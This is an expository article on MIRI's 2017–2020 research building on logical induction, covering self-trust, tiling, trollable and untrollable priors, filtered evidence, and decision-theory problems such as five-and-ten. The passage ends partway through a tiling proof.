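# Research after the logical induction paper at MIRI, 2017–2020

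## What the 2016 paper proved and what it left open

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation. Five researchers introduced it in a September 2016 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of safe advanced AI. Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI researchers and their collaborators tried to extend it into a theory of agents, meaning programs that hold beliefs, act on them, and can rely on the beliefs they will hold later.

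Most of that later work appeared as posts, first on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small technical site, and then on its successor, the Alignment Forum. The four most important authors were Scott Garrabrant, the paper's lead author; Abram Demski, a new research fellow whose hiring MIRI (2016) announced the month after the paper appeared; Sam Eisenstat; and Alex Appel. Demski, Eisenstat and Appel had all commented on the paper before publication.

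### Why probability theory does not help

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. They are uncertain only because they have not done the arithmetic, since the digit is not random and no observation of the world would settle it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about, say, a coin toss that nobody saw.

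Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that 10%. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then the claim about it is a theorem, and a theorem follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. So a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan gives the general version in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). Probabilities that satisfy the usual axioms of probability distribute belief over the structures in which the mathematical axioms hold, and every theorem is true in all of those structures. A coherent reasoner therefore gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, and further thinking can't raise it.

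The standard defence of these laws is the Dutch book argument that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who has not, and only a reasoner who already knows every theorem is safe. Garrabrant and his co-authors kept the betting test but limited the bookmaker's computing power.

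### Probabilities as prices

"Logical Induction" models a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which it must both buy and sell that share, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents.

The paper divides time into days, and each day a deductive process adds sentences to a finite list of proved ones. In its main example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

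Traders bet against the reasoner. A trader is a program that takes the day number n as input and outputs a trading strategy in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a function that takes the prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. Trading doesn't require much mathematics. For example, one simple strategy compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

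Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so a trader's holdings have a range of possible values. On day n, there is one value for each assignment of true and false to the sentences that agrees with the list so far and is propositionally consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from Boolean logic alone. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it risks only a limited sum and could win an unlimited one. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

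Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once a proof appears, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on, having risked only what it spent before the proof. A trader can also exploit the prices of sentences that are never proved. Suppose φ and ψ are undecidable, but at least one of them must be true. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost five dollars. Once "φ or ψ" joins the list of proved sentences, the bundle is worth at least ten dollars under every truth assignment consistent with that list.

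The paper proves nearly all its other theorems from the criterion by supposing that the prices have some flaw and then building a trader that profits from it. If a price swung forever between two levels, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high, so every price converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The results about prices before the limit are more surprising. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar, even if its proof will not appear for an astronomically long time. And if no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the price on day n of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, which matches the 10% probability a sensible person would assign before computing the digit.

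### How the algorithm finds the prices

It is not obvious that such a market can exist, because its prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a sentence could state that its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 or above would leave the market with no safe price. Continuity rules this trader out, because a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

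For one trader on one day, the construction starts from any list of candidate prices V and adjusts each of them by the rule

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))),

where T(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at prices V, counted as negative if it would sell. Prices go up where the trader wants to buy, go down where it wants to sell, and stay between 0 and 1. This is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unmoved. At those prices the trader buys only what already costs a full dollar and sells only what costs nothing, and it cannot profit in any assignment. A program may not be able to hit the fixed point exactly. It can, however, search through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and those gains add up to less than a dollar over all time.

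The algorithm must withstand infinitely many traders, so it combines them into one. It gives each trader a budget, scales down any order that could overdraw it, and adds the traders together with geometrically shrinking weights, bringing in one more each day. The combined trader can lose only a bounded sum, and if any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The algorithm therefore sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit, which ensures that no individual trader can exploit them either. The algorithm is computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and present the algorithm as a theoretical ideal.

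### Beliefs about later beliefs

The market is itself a program, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own future prices. The self-trust theorems concern these. For each day n, let m be some later day, chosen by a fixed computable rule. Let Xₙ be a quantity between 0 and 1 that a formula pins down, such as the output of a long computation, and write Eₙ for the reasoner's expectation on day n and Pₙ for its probability. For any efficiently computable sequence of such quantities, or of sentences φₙ,

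Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))

where ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, today's expectation of a quantity matches what the reasoner today expects to expect later, and it believes a sentence about as strongly as it expects its later self to believe it. A reasoner like this does not say "I think this is unlikely, but tomorrow I will learn that it is likely".

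A further theorem, which carries the name Self-Trust, covers the case where the reasoner supposes that its later self will be confident:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ))

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is 0 when the later probability is at or below the threshold pₙ, rises to 1 over a narrow band just above it, and stays at 1 beyond that. The sign ≳ means that the left side falls short of the right by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, conditional on later giving φ a probability above 95%, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%, even if it currently doubts φ.

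The theorem would be false without the sliding indicator. Let φₙ state that its own probability on day m will be below 0.5. Given that this later probability is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so today's reasoner should give it a probability near zero, whatever its later self assigns. The sliding indicator blurs the threshold, which lets the reasoner defer to its later self in general without having to do so on paradoxes of this kind.

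These theorems describe only where a sequence of beliefs ends up in the limit, and imply nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. If you changed a logical inductor's prices on day 10,000 to a dollar for every sentence, true or false, it would still satisfy the criterion, because wrong prices on finitely many days can lose it only a finite amount of money.

### Tiling and the Löbian obstacle

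MIRI cared about self-trust because an agent that can rewrite itself or build successors has to judge whether the new version is acceptable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI 2)*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to create successors that make decisions the same way it does, and those successors create further ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

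It is surprisingly hard for an agent that acts on proofs to trust a successor that works the same way. Suppose a parent takes an action only after proving from axioms T that the action is safe, and it is considering building a child that does the same. The parent cannot list the child's actions in advance, since a child that predictable would hardly be an improvement. It knows only that the child will have a proof from T that any action it takes is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the parent needs the principle "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem blocks this step, because T can prove that principle for a given φ only if T already proves φ. If T proved the principle for every φ, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

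The Löbian obstacle makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms. The agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than the last, and eventually one has no successor it can trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to keep successors at full strength, but nobody would want to build the resulting agents. In one case, an agent that starts from Peano arithmetic comes to believe that standard set theory is inconsistent. In the discussion under the announcement, one commenter granted that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on Löb's theorem brought safe AI any closer. The defence was that the problem is precise enough for a researcher to tell whether a proof works.

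A probabilistic reasoner seemed able to avoid this problem. If "T proves φ" is replaced with "my later self will give φ a high probability", and "φ is true" with "φ is probably true", the forbidden principle becomes something close to the Self-Trust theorem, which a computable reasoner can satisfy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, made this comparison in October 2016. But the theorem is about beliefs, and a parent agent deciding whether to build a child agent needs to trust the child's choices. In a later paper, *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that a desirable property does not generally tile in isolation, and that a tiling argument has to draw on a description of the whole agent. The later attempts to prove tiling were meant to find out whether self-trust could support such an argument.

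### What MIRI hoped for, and what was missing

On 12 October 2016 MIRI staff answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and another of the paper's authors, recalled five open problems that he had named a year earlier:

- reasoning well, in the limit, under logical uncertainty;
- identifying the best available decision, given a predictive model of the world and a utility function;
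- performing induction from inside an environment;
- identifying what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

Soares had said then that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of them within five years. He now credited logical induction with serious progress on "two (maybe three)". The theorems relate most clearly to the first and the last. He said the result raised his confidence in MIRI's methods, but he described it as one step, not a tool for aligning actual AI systems.

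"Logical Induction" describes its own limitations, beginning with the speed of convergence. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and margin of error, a deadline after which the sentence's price must stay within that margin of one dollar if the sentence is a theorem. You could then decide whether a given sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price is still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price settles below one dollar and the second search succeeds. No program can decide theoremhood for axioms as strong as Peano arithmetic, so no program can compute such deadlines for any logical inductor.

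A logical inductor also has no Bayesian prior. A Bayesian starts from one assignment of probabilities and reaches every later belief by conditioning on evidence, so it can always ask what it would have chosen before seeing the evidence. Some of the decision theories that interested MIRI rely on this. A logical inductor computes new prices each day from its current mixture of traders. Its first prices contain almost no information, and its later ones do not follow from them by Bayes' rule. Its limiting prices form a proper probability distribution, but that distribution gives every theorem probability 1, which the construction was meant to avoid. In the October session Benson-Tilsen wrote that it would be nice to understand the market in Bayesian terms, with traders as hypotheses that gain or lose probability. The obvious alternative, a prior over sentences that a reasoner updates as theorems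 arrive, soon ran into another problem, because someone might still be able to mislead the reasoner by showing it only true theorems.

The paper also has no account of action. Its criterion governs only beliefs, and its algorithm cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. A deeper difficulty is that a deterministic agent choosing between a and b has to consider what would happen if its own program returned each one, although one of these suppositions is logically false. Human mathematicians seem to manage such questions. Asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, they would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows from its falsity in classical logic. A logical inductor's probability for the false supposition goes to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that its beliefs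 conditional on that supposition are reasonable. Benson-Tilsen reported in October that MIRI could already write down agents that use logical inductors to model the world, and that in some cases these agents learn sane beliefs about their own actions, though he called these insights preliminary.

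## Proofs about belief: can true theorems mislead a Bayesian reasoner?

Demski's post "All Mathematicians are Trollable" proves that true theorems can mislead a reasoner that uses a prior over sentences, the obvious Bayesian alternative to a logical inductor. Someone can raise and lower the reasoner's confidence in an open question as often as they like by showing it only true theorems in a chosen order. The online copy is dated 28 January 2018, but MIRI (2016) listed the post as new in June 2016, three months before the logical induction paper.

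*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a prior that nobody can manipulate in this way. Demski also wrote that post, but the result is Sam Eisenstat's. People sometimes credit Garrabrant with it, but he supplied the main idea of the simplest proof that Bayesian reasoners are trollable.

### How to troll a Bayesian

Garrabrant's proof assumes that a program can compute the reasoner's probabilities, that these probabilities respect Boolean logic, and that no theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability zero.

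The proof also uses a standard fact of logic. No program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every sentence that the axioms refute, even if either answer is allowed for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

Take an open sentence x, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For any sentence t, a program can compute P(t|x), the probability of t on the supposition that x is true, and answer "yes" if it is above 1/2. This program can't separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, so either some theorem t has P(t|x) of at most 1/2, or some refutable sentence c has P(c|x) above 1/2. In the second case, "not c" is a theorem with a probability below 1/2 given x. Either way, the reasoner gives some theorem a probability of at most 1/2 on the supposition that x is true.

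The troll now announces "x implies t". This is a theorem, because t is a theorem and anything implies a theorem. It rules out the case where x is true and t is false, and it rules out nothing in which x is false. So

new odds of x = P(x and t) / P(not x) = P(t|x) × old odds ≤ ½ × old odds.

Suppose x starts with a probability of 50% and P(t|x) is 40%. The reasoner then gives 20% to "x and t", 30% to "x and not t", and 50% to "not x". The announcement rules out "x and not t", so the probability of x falls to 20/70, or about 29%.

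The revised probabilities still satisfy the three assumptions, so the troll can find another true theorem and do it again. Ten such steps take even odds to 1 to 1,024 or lower, a probability below 0.1%. Applying the same trick to "not x" pushes x back up, and twenty steps would take the odds from 1 to 1,024 to at least 1,024 to 1 in favour.

Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that you can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that conclusion hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom.

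The trick depends on the troll leaving out t itself. If the reasoner in the example also gave t a 40% chance conditional on x being false, hearing t would return x to 50%. But the troll can always move on to another theorem. If x has a proof or a refutation, the swings end when the reasoner sees it, although the reasoner may be badly wrong until then. For some undecidable sentences, the swings can go on forever.

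Demski worried less about malicious outsiders than about a reasoner trolling itself, because its own theorem prover might happen to find theorems in a misleading order. He also showed that updating on "x is provable" instead of on x doesn't solve the problem. He hoped that a successful troll might need more computing power than its target, but a follow-up post showed that it need not.

The follow-up's troll announces "x implies y" for every theorem y in turn, without any clever searching. In the simplest version of the argument, the odds of x after n announcements equal the original odds multiplied by P(y₁ and y₂ and … and yₙ | x). As n grows, this factor shrinks towards the probability, given x, that all the theorems are true together. For a computable reasoner that probability must be zero. Otherwise a program could toss coins and have a positive chance of writing out a complete, consistent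 extension of Peano arithmetic, which is known to be impossible. The same troll therefore drives the odds of x towards zero for every reasoner of this kind, even one that predicts its announcements.

### Eisenstat's prior

Eisenstat's solution was to have the reasoner update on the order of the announcements as well as their content. His construction starts with a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. It draws sentences from μ one at a time and adds each to a list, discarding any that is propositionally inconsistent with the ones already there. The probability it assigns to a sentence is the chance that the sentence ever appears on the list.

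Demski had used a similar sampling process before. Eisenstat's new idea was to read the list as the order in which the environment announces theorems. When the fifth announcement is "x implies t", the reasoner conditions on "the fifth sentence on the list is 'x implies t'", not just on "x implies t". If it conditioned only on "x implies t", Garrabrant's proof would apply and the troll would win.

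Suppose that x is still undecided, meaning that the announcements so far neither imply it nor rule it out by Boolean logic. Then x could be the next sentence on the list, and the chance of that is at least μ(x). "Not x" could also come next, with a chance of at least μ(not x). So whatever the troll has said,

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

If μ gives 1% to x and 1% to "not x", the probability of x stays between 1% and 99%. The troll therefore can't keep halving the odds of x, because seven halvings from even odds would bring them to 1 to 128, a probability below 1%.

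The beliefs also converge. Hearing "x implies t" lowers the probability of x only because "not t" might come up in the draws before x does, which would refute x. Similarly, any newly announced link between x and another sentence matters only if that sentence has a reasonable chance of coming up before x. Since μ adds up to 1, the sentences outside some finite set have a tiny combined weight. A reader's comment under the post gives a short version of this step. If μ(x) is 1% and the sentences outside the finite set have a combined weight of 0.05%, repeated draws will produce x before any of them with probability 1/1.05, or about 95%. The sentences inside the set have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so after some day the environment has ruled out every combination that it ever will. From then on, the probability of x barely changes. Its limit depends on which sentences the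 environment eventually announces, but not on their order.

A program can compute these probabilities to any desired accuracy because it can check propositional consistency. The prior enforces nothing stronger, so it may give some probability to combinations of sentences that arithmetic refutes. Recent work helps explain why a designer might accept this limitation. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that if probabilities give every truth of arithmetic probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define them, so no program can compute them. Their most natural weakening of this condition, which replaces truth with provability, makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

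In March 2018 Demski retold Eisenstat's result in hand-drawn pictures, and MIRI's *April 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed this version under his name. One reader pointed out that the floor protects very few sentences. At most 100 sentences can have a μ of 1% or more, so a troll may still be able to swing nearly all the others between 1% and 99%. It also seems arbitrary to protect only a few members of an infinite family of similar sentences. Appel replied that the beliefs still come from a probability distribution over propositionally consistent worlds, and that they converge even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because convergence in the limit gives no protection by any particular date.

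Another problem is that the reasoner never learns that its informant is selective. If someone drew blocks from a box of red and blue ones but showed you only the blue, you would eventually expect the next block you saw to be blue. A reasoner with Eisenstat's prior keeps expecting random draws from μ, however one-sided the announcements have been. Appel acknowledged this and granted that the prior avoids trolling by something of a cheat.

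Logical inductors are not Bayesian, and they avoid trolling without any such assumption about the informant, because their prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in. But convergence guarantees only that the swings will eventually stop, and a troll might cause a great many before then. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

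### Appel's attempt to learn the rules

Eisenstat's prior has one rule built in, propositional consistency, and can't learn others. For example, if a program has only ever printed true sentences, the prior can't learn from this that the next one is probably true. Appel tried to fix this in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, dated 1 February 2018.

His process keeps a pool of small programs, each of which represents a possible constraint on the list of theorems. A program reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. At each step the process does the following:

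1. It picks a random program and adds it to the pool if the program accepts the list so far.
2. It draws a sentence φ and asks every program in the pool whether it would accept the list with φ added, and whether it would accept it with "not φ" added.
3. It expels any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. It adds φ or "not φ" at random, weighted by how much probability lies with the programs that insist on each, and expels the programs on the losing side.

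When the reasoner updates on theorems, it never expels a true constraint. It expels a false one as soon as that constraint contradicts a theorem, so the true constraints should come to dominate. Appel argued this informally but did not prove it.

The programs have time limits so that we can say in advance how much computation a good approximation will take. If they printed lists of true sentences instead of checking given sentences, we might have to wait arbitrarily long to see whether a program would ever print φ.

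Appel soon found a problem. Checking full propositional consistency takes a lot of computation, and he had hoped that the process could learn a simpler rule, one that rejects a list only when it contains some premises, a statement that those premises imply "not φ", and φ itself. But a list that contains a, b, "a implies not φ" and "b implies φ" is already contradictory, and the simpler rule accepts it until either φ or "not φ" is added, then rejects it in both cases. The process expels any program that rejects both additions. So a reasoner that has seen the rule hold for every theorem so far absurdly becomes nearly certain that the rule will fail one day.

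Appel proposed fixing this by letting the process stop when it reaches such a dead end, then rescaling the probabilities of φ and "not φ" to add up to one. He reported that a program could still approximate the result in a known time, though with very loose bounds, and promised to write up the proof later.

### Selective informants

In a discussion of "All Mathematicians are Trollable" at MIRI, someone remarked that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. On this view, a sensible listener updates on the fact that the speaker chose to say x, and not just on x. In March 2020, Demski argued in "Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard" that a computable Bayesian can't fully do this.

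A simplified version of his argument has a listener who hears one sentence after another from a speaker and meets four conditions:

- The listener is certain that the speaker is honest.
- Its beliefs respect logic, so it gives no probability to hearing a sentence that the axioms refute.
- It thinks that the speaker might at some point say any sentence that the axioms don't refute.
- A program can compute how likely it thinks any finite series of statements is.

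If such a listener existed, you could find out whether the axioms refute a given sentence by running two searches at once, one for a refutation and one for a point in the conversation at which the listener gives a positive probability to hearing the sentence. One of the searches must succeed, so this would settle every case, which no program can do.

Each condition is reasonable on its own. Demski stressed that the listener's hypotheses can even include a perfect model of the speaker. He also accepted a reader's description of the difficulty, which was that the listener might, in the worst case, have to know everything the speaker will say in future to know why the speaker said something.

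Eisenstat's prior avoids trolling because it breaks the second condition. It assigns some probability to the environment announcing a sentence that arithmetic refutes, provided that Boolean logic alone doesn't reveal the contradiction. Demski later called it a pretty dumb prior and argued that any prior that avoids trolling will be dumb in a similar way. The simplified argument doesn't establish this, since it rules out only listeners that meet all four conditions, and a cleverer prior might break one of them with less serious drawbacks.

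### Demski's case against Bayes' rule

By August 2020 Demski was arguing that rational belief change need not follow Bayes' rule. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) describes his post "Radical Probabilism" as an overview of good reasoning without Bayesian updating. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Bayes' rule requires a statement that you have become certain of, and Jeffrey objected that experience often changes our beliefs without providing one. A glimpse of a cloth by candlelight, for example, might make you think it is probably green without making you sure of any sentence you could write down.

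Mathematical thinking causes the same trouble, because a reasoner can improve its beliefs by thinking longer, without observing anything new. The usual argument that Bayes' rule is the best way to update assumes that all new information arrives as statements the reasoner becomes certain of.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Garrabrant, explains a strong result in favor of Bayesian reasoning. Suppose predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If a Bayesian's prior gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,024, the Bayesian's total score will never be more than ten bits worse than that hypothesis's score, even if every hypothesis in the prior is false.

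But a reasoner can predict reasonably well and still have beliefs that never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, and a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, much like the steps of the trolling proof. The lead of heads over tails wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the Bayesian will be almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and so on forever. The standard way to rule this out is to assume realizability, which means that the true hypothesis has positive probability. Demski thinks a reasoner should converge and be well calibrated without that assumption, and he defends this view with betting arguments like the ones behind logical induction.

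A reader asked how serious this was, since a coin with a 0.500001 chance of heads would eventually settle the matter. Demski replied that the problem is much worse in mathematics, where, even without an adversary, an ordinary stream of theorems keeps moving the probabilities up and down substantially. The troll that recites every theorem in turn is evidence for his claim, because it does not exploit its target's particular weaknesses.

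The same reader also argued that you can always keep Bayes' rule by treating whatever changed your mind as an event, giving it a likelihood under each hypothesis, and conditioning on it. Demski agreed, but said that this makes the change fit Bayes' rule without using the rule to work out what the change should be. A logical inductor's new prices are a fixed point, of which there may be several, and there is no earlier proposition for it to condition on. The reader accepted this for logical induction, but still saw no practical alternative to Bayes' rule in the post. Demski admitted that he didn't yet know how to present one.

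The selective informant also appears in later work on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about its exact value. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers sums whose terms an estimator expects to average zero. If a sum has 500 terms equal to +1 and 500 equal to −1, a naive guess of zero is exactly right, but the estimate rises to 500 if an adversary correctly calculates only the positive terms. The paper says that proofs, by contrast, always bring you closer to the truth, wherever they come from. Demski's theorem shows that proofs can lead a Bayesian further from the truth if the Bayesian treats a proof of one sentence as evidence about another.

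*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) still lists cherry-picked arguments as an open challenge. It raises the possibility of defining a quality measure that gives such arguments low scores. It also discusses a method that rewards short explanations over exhaustive calculation, which would help find good arguments but would not stop bad ones from misleading the estimator.

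## Proofs and counterexamples about agents that act and trust their future selves

In April 2017, Garrabrant showed in "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory" that the obvious way to choose actions with a logical inductor can fail even when the choice is trivial. In this method, the agent uses the inductor to estimate each action's expected payoff, supposing it takes that action, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. The later attempts to prove that such an agent would trust its future self ran into the same difficulty.

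### The five-and-ten problem

Garrabrant's agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day, and its payoff is a tenth of the number it picks, so 0.5 or 1. It takes the $5 if

E(payoff | it takes $5) > E(payoff | it takes $10)

and the $10 otherwise. You would expect it to learn to take the $10. Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor with which it takes the $5 for ever.

In this market, one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the payoff will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and about 0 if the agent takes the $10. The market cancels each bet if its condition turns out false. The agent consults the prices and takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was accurate, and the market cancels its absurd bet about the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. The other traders have too little money to move the prices much, and they could not profit from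 correcting the error because the market would cancel their bets about the $10 too.

Eisenstat replied that this case can be repaired by requiring the market's prices to respect Boolean logic and to give probability 1 to everything already proved. "If the agent takes $10, the payoff is 1" has a short proof, so the rich trader can then no longer push that expectation down to 0. But he thought the example illustrated a wider problem. An agent that lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to has to generalise from experience, and it has no experience of actions it never takes.

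Another reader suggested forcing the market to give every action at least a small probability. A reply pointed out that this would not help, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

### Why exploration is an incomplete fix

Garrabrant's modified agent explores by taking an action whenever the market's probability for it drops below some small number ε, so that probability cannot settle at zero. With this exploration, the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a small fraction of days.

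An agent that makes many decisions this way might eventually try something disastrous. Garrabrant considered another drawback more serious, which is that taking an action by exploring can have different consequences from taking it by choice, especially if someone is trying to predict the agent. He illustrated this with a new payoff,

payoff = (A + 100 · P(A = 5)) / 1000,

where A is the amount the agent takes and P is the market's own probability. The agent gets a little for taking the $10 and a lot for being expected to take the $5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in which a predictor has already rewarded the people it expected to turn down a small extra prize. Leaving aside the small chance of exploration, the payoffs are:

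| | Agent takes $5 | Agent takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Market expects $5 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Market expects $10 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

An agent that almost always took the $5 would get about 0.105 a day. But the market cannot predict which days the agent will explore, so its expectation on those days is the same whichever action the agent tries, and taking the $10 yields 0.005 more. The agent therefore learns that the $10 is better. The market then comes to predict that the agent will take the $10, and the agent ends up with about 0.010 a day.

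Some decision theorists would defend taking the $10, since today's action can't change a prediction the market has already made, but the agent would earn about ten times as much if it could commit to taking the $5. Garrabrant expected similar trouble in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, an exploring agent finds that it gains from its occasional betrayals because the opponent did not predict them, so it learns to betray and the opponent learns to expect betrayal.

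### Judging only the actions taken

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid assigning any payoff to untaken actions. Their agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward, and it also estimates its own reward. It has to meet two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
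- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and in these tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the original five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "choose the $10 and expect 1" predicts the reward correctly in every test, so the agent can never justify rejecting it. After some day, the agent's own estimate must therefore always be at least 1. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must earn 1 on average, which means taking the $10 on nearly all days.

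Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner picks the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses also receive small allowances, so one with little wealth can eventually afford to bid again. Garrabrant's rich trader would have no advantage here, because a hypothesis gains wealth from actions only if the agent has taken them.

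They considered requiring the agent to randomise, as many learning algorithms do to minimise regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have paid. They rejected this because of another version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent picks option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always picks option 1 earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always picks option 2 has no regret, because both options then pay the same, but it earns only 0.25, the least it can earn in this problem.

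The theory is a good answer to the simple five-and-ten problem but does not resolve some of Garrabrant's worries. Its agent still has to test tempting hypotheses, and a test could be disastrous. The guarantee also covers only rewards that some action reliably earns. With the payoff that depends on the market's expectations, taking the $5 as a test earns about 0.005 if the market did not expect it, so the agent could keep taking the $10 and still meet both requirements. Similarly, two of these agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they are not guaranteed to.

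### The hidden bit

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. Each day the agent learns a random bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A much more powerful predictor does not know the bit, but it can work out what the agent would do in either case. The payoff is

(A + 100 · b · Q) / 1000,

where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5 when b is 0.

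The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1. It pays 0.005 on half the days and 0.110 on the others, an average of 0.0575. Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 every time and gets 0.010. When b is 0, the agent gains nothing that day from being predicted to take the $5. When b is 1, it would benefit from that prediction, but it can no longer control what it would have done if b had been 0.

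Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the $5 when b is 0. It would therefore want to replace itself with an agent that decides differently, which is a failure of tiling. Garrabrant thought such situations were common. For example, someone who has no secret may do well to act as if they might be keeping one, even if it hurts them somewhat socially, because acting the same way in both cases would help them hide a secret if they had one.

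An updateless agent would solve the problem by choosing the response it would have committed to before seeing the bit, but a logical inductor has no suitable prior for making that choice.

### Eisenstat's restricted tiling theorem

Appel's 2018 post "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" presents a limited tiling proof by Eisenstat, then analyzes what prevents a more general one.

The agent takes action 0 or 1 on each of infinitely many turns. A known formula converts the whole sequence of actions into a utility between 0 and 1, with later actions mattering less and less. On each turn, the agent picks the action with the higher expected utility, given that its future self will choose all later actions. Because it has the formula, it can calculate what an untaken action would have earned, so the five-and-ten problem does not arise.

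Let B be any program that can quickly print a list of actions. The theorem is that, in the limit, the agent does not expect to gain by letting B choose for a fixed number of turns and then taking back control. The utilities are rescaled on each turn because a few late actions would otherwise have almost no effect on the total, making the result trivial.

The main assumption is that the agent expects the same utility from "I take whatever action I choose" as from the particular action it will choose. The two expectations must converge at a rate with a computable bound, even if we suppose that the agent's last few actions were different.

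The proof extends B's control by one turn at a time. Write "B for k, then me" for letting B choose the next k actions. Then

Eₜ(B for k, then me)
≈ Eₜ(Eₜ₊ₖ(B for k, then me))
≳ Eₜ(Eₜ₊ₖ(B for k+1, then me))
≈ Eₜ(B for k+1, then me).

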